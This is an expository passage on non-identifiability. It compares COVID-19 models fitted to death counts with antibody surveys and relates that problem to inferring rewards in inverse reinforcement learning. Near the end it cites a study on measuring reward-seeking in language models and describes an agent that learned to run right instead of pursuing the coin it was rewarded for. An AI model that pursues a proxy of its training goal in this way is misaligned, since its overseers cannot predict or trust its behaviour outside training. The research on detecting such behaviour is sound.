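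## Numerical examples: when equally good fits give different predictions

People who use a fitted model often don't need its true parameters. They need the answer to a particular question, and the ambiguity does no harm if every parameter set that fits the data gives the same answer. Skalse and Abate turn this into a test for rewards. Write f(R) for the data that a reward R would produce, and g(R) for the answer someone wants, such as the best policy in a given environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if

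$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \quad \text{implies} \quad g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

for every pair of rewards. In other words, the answer has to be an identifiable combination. The same test works for epidemics if we replace the rewards with parameter sets.

### Interventions in the example city

Epidemics A and B produce the same deaths on every day in the city of one million, although in B half the city is already immune and the disease is twice as transmissible and twice as lethal. The next table shows the total deaths if something changes on day one, assuming that the vaccine works perfectly:

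| Change on day one | Deaths in A | Deaths in B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,460 | 4,460 |
| Everyone halves their contacts | 1,860 | 1,860 |
| 200,000 vaccine doses go to people chosen at random | 3,190 | 3,190 |
| 200,000 vaccine doses go to people without antibodies | 3,190 | 1,750 |

A health agency that wants to know what halving contacts would achieve can ignore the ambiguity. B has twice the transmission rate of A and half as many susceptible people, and halving both transmission rates preserves that relationship. Giving 200,000 vaccine doses at random also preserves it. The doses protect a fifth of the susceptible people in either epidemic, because half of the doses in B go to people who are already immune. If the agency tests for antibodies first and vaccinates only people without them, the relationship no longer holds, because the same doses protect a fifth of the susceptible people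 in A but two-fifths in B.

The ambiguity does more damage when transmission can vary over time. Fatality rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 percent then fit the same death curve, even with everyone susceptible at the start. Suppose that a few infectious people remain at the end, and that transmission returns to its original rate of 0.5 per day:

| Fatality rate | Still susceptible after the first wave | People each case would then infect | Deaths in a second wave |
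|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 11% | 0.3 | Almost none |
| 1% | 55% | 1.4 | About 2,800 |
| 2% | 78% | 1.9 | About 12,100 |

The city cannot determine which of these to expect, even from a perfect record of the first wave. Dankwa and colleagues cite dengue forecasts by Kao and Eisenberg that diverged in the same way.

### Fitting an epidemic before its peak

Most forecasts must start before an outbreak ends, when the data constrain the model's parameters less. In *Identifiability of Infection Model Parameters Early in an Epidemic*, Sauer, Berry and colleagues (2021) simulated an epidemic in a population of one million, using a model with an exposed state. They then tried to use only the number of infectious people to recover the transmission rate and the rates at which people leave the exposed and infectious states.

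Using data from days 50 to 100, which include the peak, the algorithm came within 0.1 percent of the true parameter values in more than 95 percent of 1,000 attempts, even though its starting guesses were off by about 50 percent. Using data from days 0 to 50, it could not determine the parameters. A Bayesian method also failed on this earlier period, so the problem was not specific to one algorithm.

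As in the three-state model, early data reveal little more than the growth rate. The numbers of exposed and infectious people soon grow in a fixed proportion to each other, at the same exponential rate λ (here a growth rate, not the noise level of an agent). If people are exposed for L days on average and infectious for D days, then

$$R_0 = (1 + \lambda L)(1 + \lambda D)$$

One known number cannot determine three parameters, so the parameter sets that fit form a two-dimensional surface. Sauer and colleagues note that matching the counts exactly from the first day onward would leave only a one-dimensional curve. But the differences that narrow the surface to a curve fade exponentially, and early counts are usually the noisiest. In their simulations, the best-fitting parameter sets spread over the whole surface.

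In their main example, λ is about 0.142 per day, L is 5 and D is 2. The next table compares these values with two other points on the surface:

| Days exposed | Days infectious | R0 | Share eventually infected | R0 if everyone halves their contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 64% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.2 | 84% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.2 | 98% | 2.1 |

All three epidemics grow by about 15 percent a day at first. If contacts halve, the first dies out, the second grows slowly and the third keeps spreading quickly. For epidemics A and B, we could reliably predict the effect of halving contacts because the complete death curve had fixed the removal rate. Here the removal rate is one of the unknowns. Whether an ambiguity matters therefore depends on both the question and how much of the epidemic the data cover.

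Forecasts without an intervention are more reliable, at least for parameters close to the truth. Sauer and colleagues started from a slightly wrong parameter set on the surface and changed all three parameters at random by about 10 percent. The 30 epidemics they simulated this way varied widely. When they changed only two parameters and calculated the third to keep the growth rate the same, the 30 simulated epidemics stayed much closer to the true one. They informally estimate that such forecasts are useful if the parameters are within about 20 percent of the true values. The parameters in the first and last rows of the table are much further away than that, and they give different final epidemic sizes even without an intervention.

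Sauer and colleagues found a similar surface for a COVID-19 model that separates reported from unreported infections. The equation for the surface does not include the share of infections that are reported, so before the peak a modeller could choose any reporting share and still match the reported infections.

### Fitting a whole outbreak with almost any R0

A complete outbreak should solve the problem in theory, because the decline contains information that the growth phase lacks. *Ambiguity in identifying parameters of an SIR model when fitting epidemic incidence data* (Shayak, Jahedi and Yorke, 2026) proves this for the three-state model when everyone is susceptible at first and an unknown but constant share of cases is reported. If $D$ is the average duration of infectiousness and $S_\infty$ is the share of people who escape infection, new cases grow at a rate of $(R_0 - 1)/D$ at the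 start and shrink at a rate of $(1 - R_0 S_\infty)/D$ at the end. Dividing the second rate by the first cancels $D$, and because $R_0$ determines $S_\infty$, the ratio depends only on $R_0$. Each value of the ratio corresponds to exactly one $R_0$.

They also prove that for every R0 above 1, the model can produce an outbreak with the same number of cases, the same average date of infection and the same spread of dates as any given outbreak. The proof starts with an epidemic that has the chosen R0. Stretching or compressing time, which changes D but not R0, matches the spread. Shifting the epidemic's dates matches the average date, and changing the share of cases reported matches the total.

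Two curves can agree on these three statistics and still have different shapes, and Shayak and colleagues warn that such a match is not necessarily a good fit. The theorem therefore does not show that every R0 fits the data.

Their fits to real data are better evidence of practical trouble. They used daily cases of the Omicron variant over 84 days in New York City and London, from late November 2021 to February 2022. For each duration of infectiousness, they found the R0, starting value and reporting scale that brought the model closest to the data. Each city had two durations at which the error reached a local minimum:

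| | Days infectious | R0 | Relative error | Early growth per day | Late decline per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, short duration | 2.9 | 1.5 | 6.4% | 0.174 | 0.130 |
| New York, long duration | 25.6 | 5.5 | 5.9% | 0.175 | 0.038 |
| London, short duration | 1.9 | 1.3 | 12.7% | 0.147 | 0.124 |
| London, long duration | 29.1 | 5.3 | 11.7% | 0.149 | 0.033 |

(The last figure follows from their formula. They print 0.0019, along with a claim that 17.7 percent of people escape infection, but an R0 of 5.3 leaves only about 0.5 percent uninfected.)

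In New York, every duration between 2.9 and 25.6 days gave an error of about 6 percent. The curves for the two extremes almost coincide, apart from a small gap in the tail, but their predictions differ widely. The 2.9-day fit implies that about 59 percent of the population caught the variant and that halving contacts would have prevented the outbreak. The 25.6-day fit implies that more than 99 percent caught it and that about 90 percent would still have been infected if contacts had been halved.

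The growth rates agree closely but the rates of decline differ, so the tail of the outbreak should show which fit is right. Shayak and colleagues measured both rates directly from the data and obtained an R0 of 3.5 for New York and 8.1 for London, neither of which matches any of the four fits. They describe the method as primarily theoretical. Late in an outbreak there are few cases, so small changes in testing or behaviour can easily change the apparent rate of decline. An epidemiologist who knows from other studies how long people stay infectious would rule out most of these fits, but the case counts don't provide that information.

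In 2020, Roda and colleagues attributed the wide variation among early COVID-19 forecasts for Wuhan to non-identifiability. A later systematic review, cited by Shayak and colleagues, found published estimates of COVID-19's R0 ranging from 0.4 to 12.58. Some of that range reflects real differences between places and periods, so non-identifiability need not explain all of it.

### Learning from two epidemics at once

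A wave can stop growing because people reduce their contacts or because the most susceptible people have already caught the disease. Mohammed, Robertson and Gomes (2025), in *On the simultaneous inference of susceptibility distributions and intervention effects*, tested whether modellers can separate these causes. Their model has an exposed state and lets susceptibility vary from person to person. They measure this variation with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. With an R0 of 3 and no intervention, an epidemic infects around 90 percent of people if everyone is equally susceptible, but only around 50 percent if the coefficient is 1.41.

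Researchers simulated 200 outbreaks in a population of 100,000 with a coefficient of variation in susceptibility of 1.41. Contacts began to fall on day 15, and from day 20 transmission stayed at 30 percent of normal. The researchers then fitted two models to the first 100 days, one with variation in susceptibility and one without. Both fitted the data reasonably well, although the first scored better on a standard statistical criterion. The model without variation estimated transmission at 24 percent of normal instead of 30, because its estimate of the intervention's effect included a reduction caused by the loss of highly susceptible people.

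This small error had a large effect on the forecast for the next 150 days. The model without variation predicted a second wave that peaked at about 2,750 cases a day, nearly four times as high as the first. The model with variation predicted a peak of between 300 and 1,000, close to the simulated truth. The two fits disagreed about what would happen after restrictions ended but agreed about the period under restrictions, when a second wave was impossible because each case infected at most 0.9 others on average.

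The two causes were hard to separate even with the correct model. Its estimates of the variation in susceptibility and of the remaining transmission had a correlation of 0.97, so a higher value of one could almost compensate for a higher value of the other. Mohammed and colleagues therefore fitted two epidemics at once. The second had the same parameters and intervention dates but started with ten times as many infected people, so the intervention began at a later stage of that epidemic.

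| | Width of 95% interval, one epidemic | Width of 95% interval, two epidemics | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 0.090 | 0.038 | 57.6% |
| Variation in susceptibility | 0.571 | 0.043 | 92.5% |
| Day contacts began to fall | 1.174 | 0.667 | 43.2% |
| Transmission remaining under restrictions | 0.055 | 0.008 | 86.1% |

The second epidemic helps because many of its most susceptible people have already been infected before contacts fall, so the effect of their loss can be seen separately from the effect of the intervention. Two epidemics at the same stage would mostly provide more data of the same kind. In the simulations, the correlations tended to fall as the difference between the two epidemics' starting sizes grew.

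Watching one agent in two environments works similarly, since the hidden quantity stays the same while something known about the situation changes. But the agent's second environment removes a structural ambiguity. In the simulations of Mohammed and colleagues, one epidemic was enough to recover the right parameters on average, and the second made the estimates more precise. They assumed that every infection was counted, that almost everyone was susceptible at first, and that the durations of the disease stages were known. The first two assumptions rule out the scaling by c.

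The assumption of shared parameters also needs evidence. Two regions may respond differently to the same restrictions, and an agent may want different things in different settings. Fitting the data from both regions or settings jointly could then give precise but wrong estimates.

### Measuring how different two rewards are

Skalse and Abate's STARC metrics are a family of distances that measure how much the difference between two rewards matters, which a list of all the changes that leave a policy intact does not show. The standard version first removes the parts of each reward that cannot affect how policies compare in a given environment, such as potential shaping. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and takes half the ordinary distance between them. The result is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A small distance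 guarantees that someone who optimises one reward loses little under the other.

The diameter of an indistinguishable set is the largest distance between any two of its members, or the limit that such distances approach. Skalse and Abate prove that, for either version of the noisily optimal agent, the diameter is 0 if the environment and the discount factor stay the same. All the rewards that fit then rank policies in the same order, so the ambiguity of one free number per state does not affect the ranking.

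For a perfectly optimal agent, the rewards that fit agree on the best policies but can rank inferior ones differently.

Any change to the transition probabilities, however small, raises the diameter from 0 to 1. So does any change to the discount factor, but only if the agent's actions can affect where it goes. Some pairs of rewards that agreed completely in the first environment disagree almost completely in the second.

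A small change can do this in the two-state example. Suppose that switching from A starts to fail 5 percent of the time. The action reward and the destination reward still predict almost the same behaviour, but v(B) − v(A) can be any number. If it is 400, each attempt to leave A reduces the agent's reward by about 200, and arriving in B adds 200 in future reward. These amounts cancel as long as every attempt succeeds. With one attempt in twenty failing, the agent loses an average of 10 per attempt, so it would try to switch less than once in a thousand times.

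This reward fits the original behaviour perfectly, but it assigns values of hundreds of units that cancel almost exactly, while the agent's choices depend on differences of one or two. The theorem describes the worst case and sets no limit on these values, because the distance ignores the overall size of a reward. An observer with reason to rule out very large rewards could safely ignore a 5 percent failure rate, but not a complete breakdown.

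### Changes that every remaining reward agrees on

The effects of some interventions can be predicted even though the reward is unknown. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues have studied which interventions these are in the economists' version of the model.

Suppose the agent receives a bonus of one unit of reward each time it stays in A, and nothing else changes. Under the action reward, it would then switch from A about 56 percent of the time instead of 80 percent. The rate would be the same under the destination reward and every other reward that fits. Any two of these rewards differ only by potential shaping, and adding the same bonus to both doesn't change that difference, so they still produce the same policy.

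Suppose instead that an intervention halves whatever the agent gains or loses by switching from A. This raises the payoff by 0.11 with the action reward and by 1.11 with the destination reward. The observer cannot know whether to expect the agent to switch 81 percent of the time, as it would with the action reward, or 89 percent of the time, as it would with the destination reward.

The epidemic example has the opposite pattern. Equally good fits gave the same prediction for halving the transmission rate, but different predictions for removing a fixed number of susceptible people. The patterns differ because epidemic parameters trade off by multiplication and rewards by addition. Multiplying an epidemic parameter by a known factor therefore has the same effect in every set that fits, as does adding a known amount to a reward. In both cases, the fits give the same prediction if the intervention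 preserves the relationship that made them indistinguishable.

Forecasts under unchanged conditions often pass this test without further argument, because they extend the observed behaviour and so need only what the data already determine. Each intervention has to be checked separately, and even a safe one may require information that the data don't provide, such as the scale of the reward if the payment is in money.

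### How wrong the decision rule can be

These results assume that the observer models the agent's decision rule correctly. Skalse and Abate also ask how far the assumed rule can differ from the true one before the inference fails. They call an assumed rule robust to a different true rule if every reward the observer might infer is equivalent, for the purpose at hand, to the agent's true reward.

An observer who assumes that an agent is Boltzmann-rational may want to know only which actions are best in the same environment. The inference succeeds for every reward if the agent takes each action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. This is because Boltzmann rationality implies that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. If that is also true of the real agent, the inferred and true rewards have the same best actions. If the agent most often does something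 else, the observer will mistake that action for the best.

This condition allows large errors in the assumed amount of noise. With two actions, the agent could choose the better one 51 or 99 percent of the time. But the condition excludes agents with systematic habits, such as the procrastinating Alice in Steinhardt and Evans's simulation, and it can also exclude the entropy-regularised agent. If a traveller usually takes the direct train for fear of missing a connection, an observer who assumes the Boltzmann-rational version would conclude that a perfect planner would take it too.

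Assuming the wrong discount factor can be as harmful as changing it. If the observer assumes 0.5 and the agent uses 0.49, some of the rewards that fit under the assumption make entirely different behaviour optimal at 0.49. As in the example with a 5 percent failure rate, these rewards have very large values that almost cancel.

### Choosing an answer that limits the damage

The test by Skalse and Abate gives a yes or no. It fails if two rewards give even slightly different answers, which Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, consider a drawback, since a small disagreement may not matter. They propose measuring how much someone could lose. For each possible answer x, they find the reward in the indistinguishable set that would make x most costly, and then choose the answer whose worst case is least bad:

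$$\min_{x}\ \max_{R}\ L(R, x)$$

Here L(R, x) is the loss from giving answer x if R is the true reward. The resulting worst-case loss measures how uninformative the data are for that purpose. If it is too high, the observer needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee.

In their example, a simulated person called Alice values items on a three-lane road at 0.7 for a ball, 0.1 for a square and 0.2 for a triangle. The learner doesn't know these values and has to estimate how much better it is, by Alice's standards, to keep steering right than to keep steering left. The true difference is 0.39. The learner has six pieces of evidence from demonstrations and comparisons, and rewards consistent with all six give estimates from −0.62 to 1.02.

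The safest estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Most existing methods pick any reward that fits and treat it as the truth. In the worst case, such a method would return 1.02 when the truth was −0.62, an error of 1.64, twice the midpoint's largest possible error. The range includes both positive and negative numbers, so the evidence still doesn't show which way Alice would prefer to steer.

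The range is finite only because Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to values between 0 and 1. In the two-state example, where rewards had no such limits, the agent might try to switch after the breakdown with any probability between 0 and 100 percent. The safest prediction is then 50 percent, with a possible error of 50 points, which anyone could make without observing the agent. Similarly, if we consider only fatality rates between 0.5 and 2 percent for the city, the safest forecast for the second wave is about 6,050 deaths, with a possible error of about 6,050.

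## The COVID-19 record: death-fitted models checked against antibody surveys

In the spring of 2020, two groups fitted epidemic models to the UK's COVID-19 deaths. One group's fits implied that between a third and two-thirds of the population had caught the virus by 19 March, while the other's implied that only about one person in twenty had caught it by 4 May. Researchers soon tested large random samples of people for antibodies, which gave a direct check on both estimates.

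### The Oxford model

Lourenço, Paton and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental principles of epidemic spread*, used a version of the three-state model in which cumulative deaths are

$$\Lambda(t) = N\rho\theta\, z(t - \psi)$$

Here N is the population, z is the share that has been infected so far, and ψ is the delay between infection and death. Only a fraction ρ of people are at risk of severe disease, and θ is the probability that such a person dies if infected. The infection fatality rate is therefore ρθ. Massonis and colleagues found that ρ and θ cannot be estimated separately from any death curve.

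The Oxford group fitted the first 15 days of deaths in the UK and in Italy, a period short enough to avoid the effects of control measures. They took the other parameters from ranges in earlier studies and tried several values of ρ:

| Share at risk (ρ) | R0 | UK, infected by 19 March | Italy, infected by 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 2.25 | 36% | 60% |
| About 1% | 2.75 | 40% | 64% |
| About 0.1% | 2.25 | 68% | 80% |

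All three versions closely reproduce the UK's reported deaths, so the death data could not be used to determine which ρ was right. Raising R0 from 2.25 to 2.75 changes the estimated share of the UK infected by 4 percentage points, while lowering ρ from 1 to 0.1 percent changes it by 32. Whether the estimate was a third or two-thirds of the country therefore depended largely on the modellers' choice of ρ.

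Each death implies ten times as many infections when ρ is 0.1 percent as when it is 1 percent. The model accounts for the extra infections by starting the epidemic about six days earlier. UK transmission begins four days before the first confirmed case when ρ is 0.1 percent, and a couple of days after it when ρ is 1 percent. Infections can grow tenfold in six days if they double slightly faster than every two days. Nobody had observed the start of the epidemic, so either date was possible.

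Most of the infections in the table were also too recent to have caused any of the recorded deaths. With ρ at 1 percent, only about 0.08 percent of the UK had caught the virus by 5 March, when the country reported its first death. The modelled share rises to 36 percent two weeks later on the assumption that transmission continued unchecked. Deaths typically follow infection by two weeks or more, so the deaths up to 19 March provide almost no evidence about whether that assumption was right.

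Lourenço and colleagues recognised the ambiguity and called for urgent antibody surveys. They pointed out that the share already immune is inversely related to the share at risk, so measuring the first would determine the second. They nevertheless suggested in their abstract that the epidemics had already produced "significant levels of herd immunity in both countries", which follows only if ρ is small. The version posted on 22 December 2020 no longer listed three of the eight original authors. According to a note, some authors had withdrawn because of "partial misinterpretation" of the report's intentions and results.

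### The Imperial model

Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues at Imperial College London fitted a model to deaths in 11 European countries up to 4 May 2020 (*Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, 2020). They fixed the fatality rate in advance, using earlier research and adjusting for each country's age structure and contact patterns. The model infers the number of infections from the deaths and the fatality rate, then spreads these infections over the preceding weeks according to the usual delay between infection and death. Their growth gives $R_t$, the average number of people each case infects at time t.

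"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" put the number of people who had caught the virus in 11 countries at 12 to 15 million, or 3.2 to 4.0 percent of their combined population. The estimated share was 5.1 percent in the UK and 5.5 percent in Spain.

These estimates depend heavily on the fatality rate. The 11 countries had recorded 128,928 deaths, about one for every hundred estimated infections. At a tenth of that fatality rate, the same deaths would have implied roughly 120 to 150 million infections, or 32 to 40 percent of the population. With a different path for $R_t$, the lower rate could have fitted the deaths just as well, as in the example city when transmission could vary freely.

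Flaxman and colleagues also estimated that interventions had prevented about 3.1 million deaths. That figure depends on the fatality rate too. If the disease killed 0.1 percent of the people it infected, it could have killed at most 375,000 of the 375 million people in these countries. The calculation also assumes that nobody would have changed their behaviour without government measures, so Flaxman and colleagues call it illustrative.

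### What the surveys found

Spain's national survey, ENE-COVID, selected 35,883 households across all 50 provinces. Its first round ran from 27 April to 11 May 2020 (American College of Cardiology, *Seroprevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain*, 2020). The survey had 61,075 participants, and more than 10 percent of people around Madrid had antibodies, compared with less than 3 percent in coastal areas (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020). Estimated national antibody prevalence was 5.0 percent (95% interval 4.7 to 5.4) by the finger-prick test and 4.6 percent (4.3 to 5.0) by the laboratory test (NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain (ENE-COVID)*).

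The English survey, REACT-2, posted home test kits to 121,976 randomly selected adults, and 105,651 completed the test between 20 June and 13 July 2020. *SARS-CoV-2 antibody prevalence in England following the first peak of the pandemic* (Ward, Atchison and colleagues, 2021) estimates that 6.0 percent of adults (5.8 to 6.1), or about 3.4 million people, had antibodies, after correcting for test errors and uneven response rates. The figure for London was 13.0 percent.

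| | Oxford model | Imperial model, by 4 May | Antibody survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 36–68% by 19 March | 5.1% (4.0–6.5) | 6.0% of adults in England, June–July |
| Spain | Not modelled | 5.5% (4.4–7.0) | 4.6–5.0%, April–May |

The English survey is incompatible with all three Oxford scenarios for the UK. If 36 percent of people had caught the virus by March, the survey must have missed five out of every six of them, and if 68 percent had, more than nine out of ten. The discrepancy would be even larger because people kept catching the virus between March and July.

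Ward and colleagues also used the survey to estimate the fatality rate. Dividing deaths by infections gave 0.90 percent outside care homes. This rules out a ρ of 0.1 percent, because the fatality rate cannot exceed the share of people at risk. If ρ were 1 percent, nine out of ten at-risk people who caught the virus would have to die. Hospital evidence also suggests that ρ was higher. *Agreement between seroprevalence- and model-based estimates of COVID-19 burden* (Owusu-Boaitey, Böttcher and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3 to 5 percent of infections in the United States led to a hospital stay.

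Deaths alone would eventually have cast doubt on the most extreme scenario. If only 0.1 percent of England's 56.3 million people were at risk, at most about 56,000 could die, and England had already recorded 30,180 deaths outside care homes by the time of the survey. But with ρ at 1 percent, 563,000 people would have been at risk, and the recorded deaths would have been only about 5 percent of them. The death count could not have ruled this out without a survey or other outside evidence.

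Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues argue that good surveys confirmed the early models. In March 2020, Imperial's modellers projected a fatality rate of 0.9 percent for Great Britain, and three random-sample surveys later implied about 1 percent. The projection was close because of the evidence from which the modellers took that rate, not because of any fit to the death curve.

### Could the surveys have been wrong?

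Antibodies fade, and Ward and colleagues note that levels may start to fall about 90 days after infection. Many people in England caught the virus in March or early April, so a survey in late June and July probably missed some of them. The American College of Cardiology also notes, in its main points about the Spanish survey, that some people may never develop detectable antibodies.

These problems are too small to reconcile the surveys with the Oxford scenarios. If the English survey had missed half of all past infections, the true share infected would have been 12 percent, a third of the lowest UK scenario. In the Spanish survey, which took place earlier, when antibodies had had less time to fade, still only about 5 percent of people had them. *Estimating the COVID-19 infection fatality ratio accounting for seroreversion using statistical modelling* (Brazeau, Verity and colleagues, 2022)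 allowed for the loss of antibodies when estimating fatality rates. Its rates for each age group are close to those that Imperial modelled in early 2020, according to Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues.

False positives would only make the discrepancy worse, because they mean that fewer people had really caught the virus than the raw results suggest.

Poor sampling can do more damage, because a survey whose sample does not represent the population can resolve the ambiguity in the wrong direction. In April 2020, researchers tested people from a marketing database in Los Angeles and people recruited through advertisements in Santa Clara County. Both surveys implied a fatality rate of about 0.2 percent. Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues explain that people who suspected they had been exposed were more likely to volunteer, which made infections look more common and the disease less deadly. Fatality rates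 that low supported projections of at most 40,000 deaths in the United States, but at least a million people had died there by the end of 2021.

An antibody survey counts people who have had the virus, so even a perfect one does not reveal what share of the population was initially susceptible. If half the population had protection that the test could not detect, perhaps from exposure to related viruses, the survey would still have found antibodies in 6 percent of adults. However, Owusu-Boaitey and colleagues report that the virus eventually proved able to infect as large a share of the population as the models had projected. That would be hard to explain if half the population had lasting protection, unless new variants overcame it.

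No single fatality rate applies everywhere. In the English data, the rate is 0.03 percent at ages 15 to 44 and 11.64 percent at 75 and over, so the average depends on who catches the virus. It also depends on which deaths researchers count. Ward and colleagues estimated a rate of up to 1.58 percent when they included care homes and used excess deaths (those above the normal number for the time of year) instead of confirmed COVID-19 deaths.

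### What the deaths showed about timing

Death counts can still reveal roughly when infections rose and fell. Write $i_t$ for new infections on day t, φ for the fatality rate, and $p_\tau$ for the probability that a fatal infection leads to death after τ days. Expected deaths on day t are then

$$D_t = \sum_{\tau} \varphi\, i_{t-\tau}\, p_\tau = \sum_{\tau} f_{t-\tau}\, p_\tau$$

where $f_t = \varphi\, i_t$ is the number of new infections that will prove fatal. To recover $f_t$ from deaths, a researcher needs to know the delays but not the fatality rate. If the fatality rate stays roughly constant, total infections rise and fall at the same times as fatal ones.

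The statistician Simon Wood used this approach in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* (2021). He concluded that fatal infections in the UK were probably already falling before the full lockdown took effect on 24 March 2020. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, they began to fall only a day or two later.

The English antibody survey suggests a later peak. Ward and colleagues asked participants with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and the most common answer was the first week of April. Symptoms appear about five days after infection on average, so infections would have peaked around the end of March, after lockdown began. But participants were recalling dates from about three months earlier, and the survey's curve groups them by week. The peak reconstructed from deaths is uncertain too, because an error in the assumed delays would shift it.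 The two estimates differ by only a few days, and neither is precise enough to establish whether infections peaked before or after lockdown began.

### Which measures reduced transmission?

Flaxman and colleagues concluded that lockdowns had reduced $R_t$ by 81 percent. The surveys could not test this claim, because they show how many people caught the virus but not why transmission fell.

In *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread*, Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020) examined the claim using the original code. The Imperial model has five kinds of measure: lockdowns, bans on public events, school closures, self-isolation and social distancing. Each multiplies $R_t$ by some factor from the day it begins. The 11 countries introduced all their measures within 22 days in March, most of them within a week.

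A model fitted to deaths cannot separate the effects of two measures that begin on the same day. If $R_t$ falls by 82 percent, one measure may have caused the whole fall, or each may have cut transmission by 58 percent. The deaths would be the same, because they depend only on the product of the two factors. Gustafsson and colleagues take logarithms, treat the problem as an ordinary linear regression, and calculate the best precision that any unbiased method could achieve. Relative to the noise in the data, the smallest possible variance is 0.0015 for the sum of the five effects but between 0.010 and 0.039 for each effect separately, so the data determine the combined effect of the measures much more precisely than their individual effects.

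The model's starting assumptions also favoured a single dominant measure. The Imperial group used a Bayesian method, which assigns a probability density to each combination of effects before considering the data. Gustafsson and colleagues compare two combinations that reduce transmission by about the same total amount. The density was 64.3 for one large effect with five negligible ones, and 0.0023 for six equal effects, a ratio of about 28,000 to 1. (The sixth effect is an adjustment to the last measure in each country.)

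In the ten countries that had a lockdown, the model attributed nearly all the fall in transmission to it. In Sweden, which had none, the model attributed a similar fall to another measure that appeared to do very little elsewhere. Which measure this was depended on small choices, such as how large a gathering had to be before a ban on it counted as a ban on public events. In the published version it was the ban on public events, which was estimated to have cut transmission by 71 percent in Sweden and by less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. Kristian Soltesz, one of the critics, told Lund University that individual measures may well have worked, but that the model could not show how effective each one was.

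Flaxman and colleagues accept part of this criticism in their paper, writing that the measures came too close together to estimate the separate effect of any except lockdown. They defend the lockdown estimate because the effect remained large in every country when they let it vary between countries. That check does not answer the objection, because in most countries lockdown was the last of several measures introduced close together. In January 2021, in the blog post *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?*, Flaxman replied to another study that had found no clear benefit from stricter measures. He argued that second and third lockdowns had by then made the effects visible "with the naked eye", and gave Ireland as an example. Later lockdowns are more useful evidence because they began at different times and from different starting conditions, like the second epidemic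 in the simulations by Mohammed and colleagues.

Using more types of data did not end the dispute. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (2021), Knock, Whittles and colleagues fitted a much more detailed model to deaths, hospital records, virus tests and antibody surveys together, so they could estimate the fatality rate instead of assuming it. They found that it fell from 1.00 to 0.79 percent during 2020. They also concluded that only national lockdowns had consistently brought the reproduction number below one, and that locking down a week earlier could have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600.

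Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt this model in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021). The original let the trend in transmission change only on 12 selected dates, when the government announced or introduced measures. Wood and Wit let transmission follow a smooth curve instead, and corrected two of the assumed delays. In their version, the reproduction number probably fell below one some days before each of the first two lockdowns. They reject the estimate of how many deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented, but they do not claim that lockdowns had no effect. Antibody data had largely settled how many people caught the virus, but the estimated timing of the fall in transmission still depended on how freely the model let the transmission rate change.

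### How much one survey adds

Pant, Levine and colleagues (2026) used simulated epidemics to test how much an antibody survey improves a fit in *Resolving parameter uncertainty in SIR models through population-level serological surveillance*. They used reported cases, which leave the same ambiguity as deaths.

The first fitted model wrongly treated the reported cases as all the infections. When only one infection in 50 was reported, the fitted curve was within 2 percent of the data, but the estimated recovery rate was wrong by about 1,000 percent and the transmission rate by about 500 percent.

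They then treated the share of infections that were reported as unknown and ran more than 1,000 fits from random starting points. Many matched the reported cases perfectly but implied very different numbers of infections. Adding a single measurement of the share of people still susceptible brought the fits close to the true epidemic. Fitting to that measurement alone left a wide range of possible epidemics, because it shows the size of an epidemic but little about its course over time. Combining the two also worked well when the case counts had random errors of 40 percent and the survey had random errors of 10 percent.

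Systematic errors were more harmful. When the survey underestimated past infections by 10 to 30 percent, larger errors moved the fitted epidemic further from the truth. Pant and colleagues also assume that the reporting share stays constant and that the case data cover the whole epidemic, so a survey during the first weeks of an outbreak might help less. They estimate that testing 1,000 people in a population of one million would cost about $69,000 and would give a reliable estimate if more than 2 percent have had the disease.

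Some decisions do not need an antibody survey. Pant and colleagues show that reported cases alone determine $R_t$, so a government can tell whether an outbreak is growing even with a model that is badly wrong about the number of infections. It needs a more accurate infection count to estimate how many people could still catch the disease.

In March 2020, the Oxford group's three UK curves already matched the reported deaths closely, so a better fit would not have helped researchers choose between 36 and 68 percent infected. The English survey ruled out both figures because it estimated the share infected from antibody tests, without using death counts or assuming a fatality rate.

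## Experiments on language models whose training goal is known

Researchers who infer a language model's goals from its behaviour rarely have an independent check like the antibody surveys, but they can create one. They choose the training reward or plant a goal themselves, try to infer it from the trained model's behaviour, and compare the result with the original.

However, a model may not hold the goal it was rewarded for in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An observer who saw only such levels could infer a reward for coins, find that it matched the training reward exactly, and still be wrong about what the agent would do if the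 coin were moved.

Recovering the training reward tests the inference method. To find out what a model pursues, researchers also need situations in which different goals lead to different behaviour.

### Reconstructing a reward for harmless text

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model standing in for human raters scores the language model's replies, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. They then tried to reconstruct the reward from the models' outputs.

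The method compares toxic text from before RLHF with harmless text from after it, and adjusts a reward function until the harmless text scores higher by a set margin. Joselowitz and colleagues fitted only a linear layer on top of the model's internal representation of the text. They used 1,500 sentences for fitting and 500 for testing, and then trained the original models again with the reconstructed reward:

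| | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences classified correctly | 84.2% | 88.5% |
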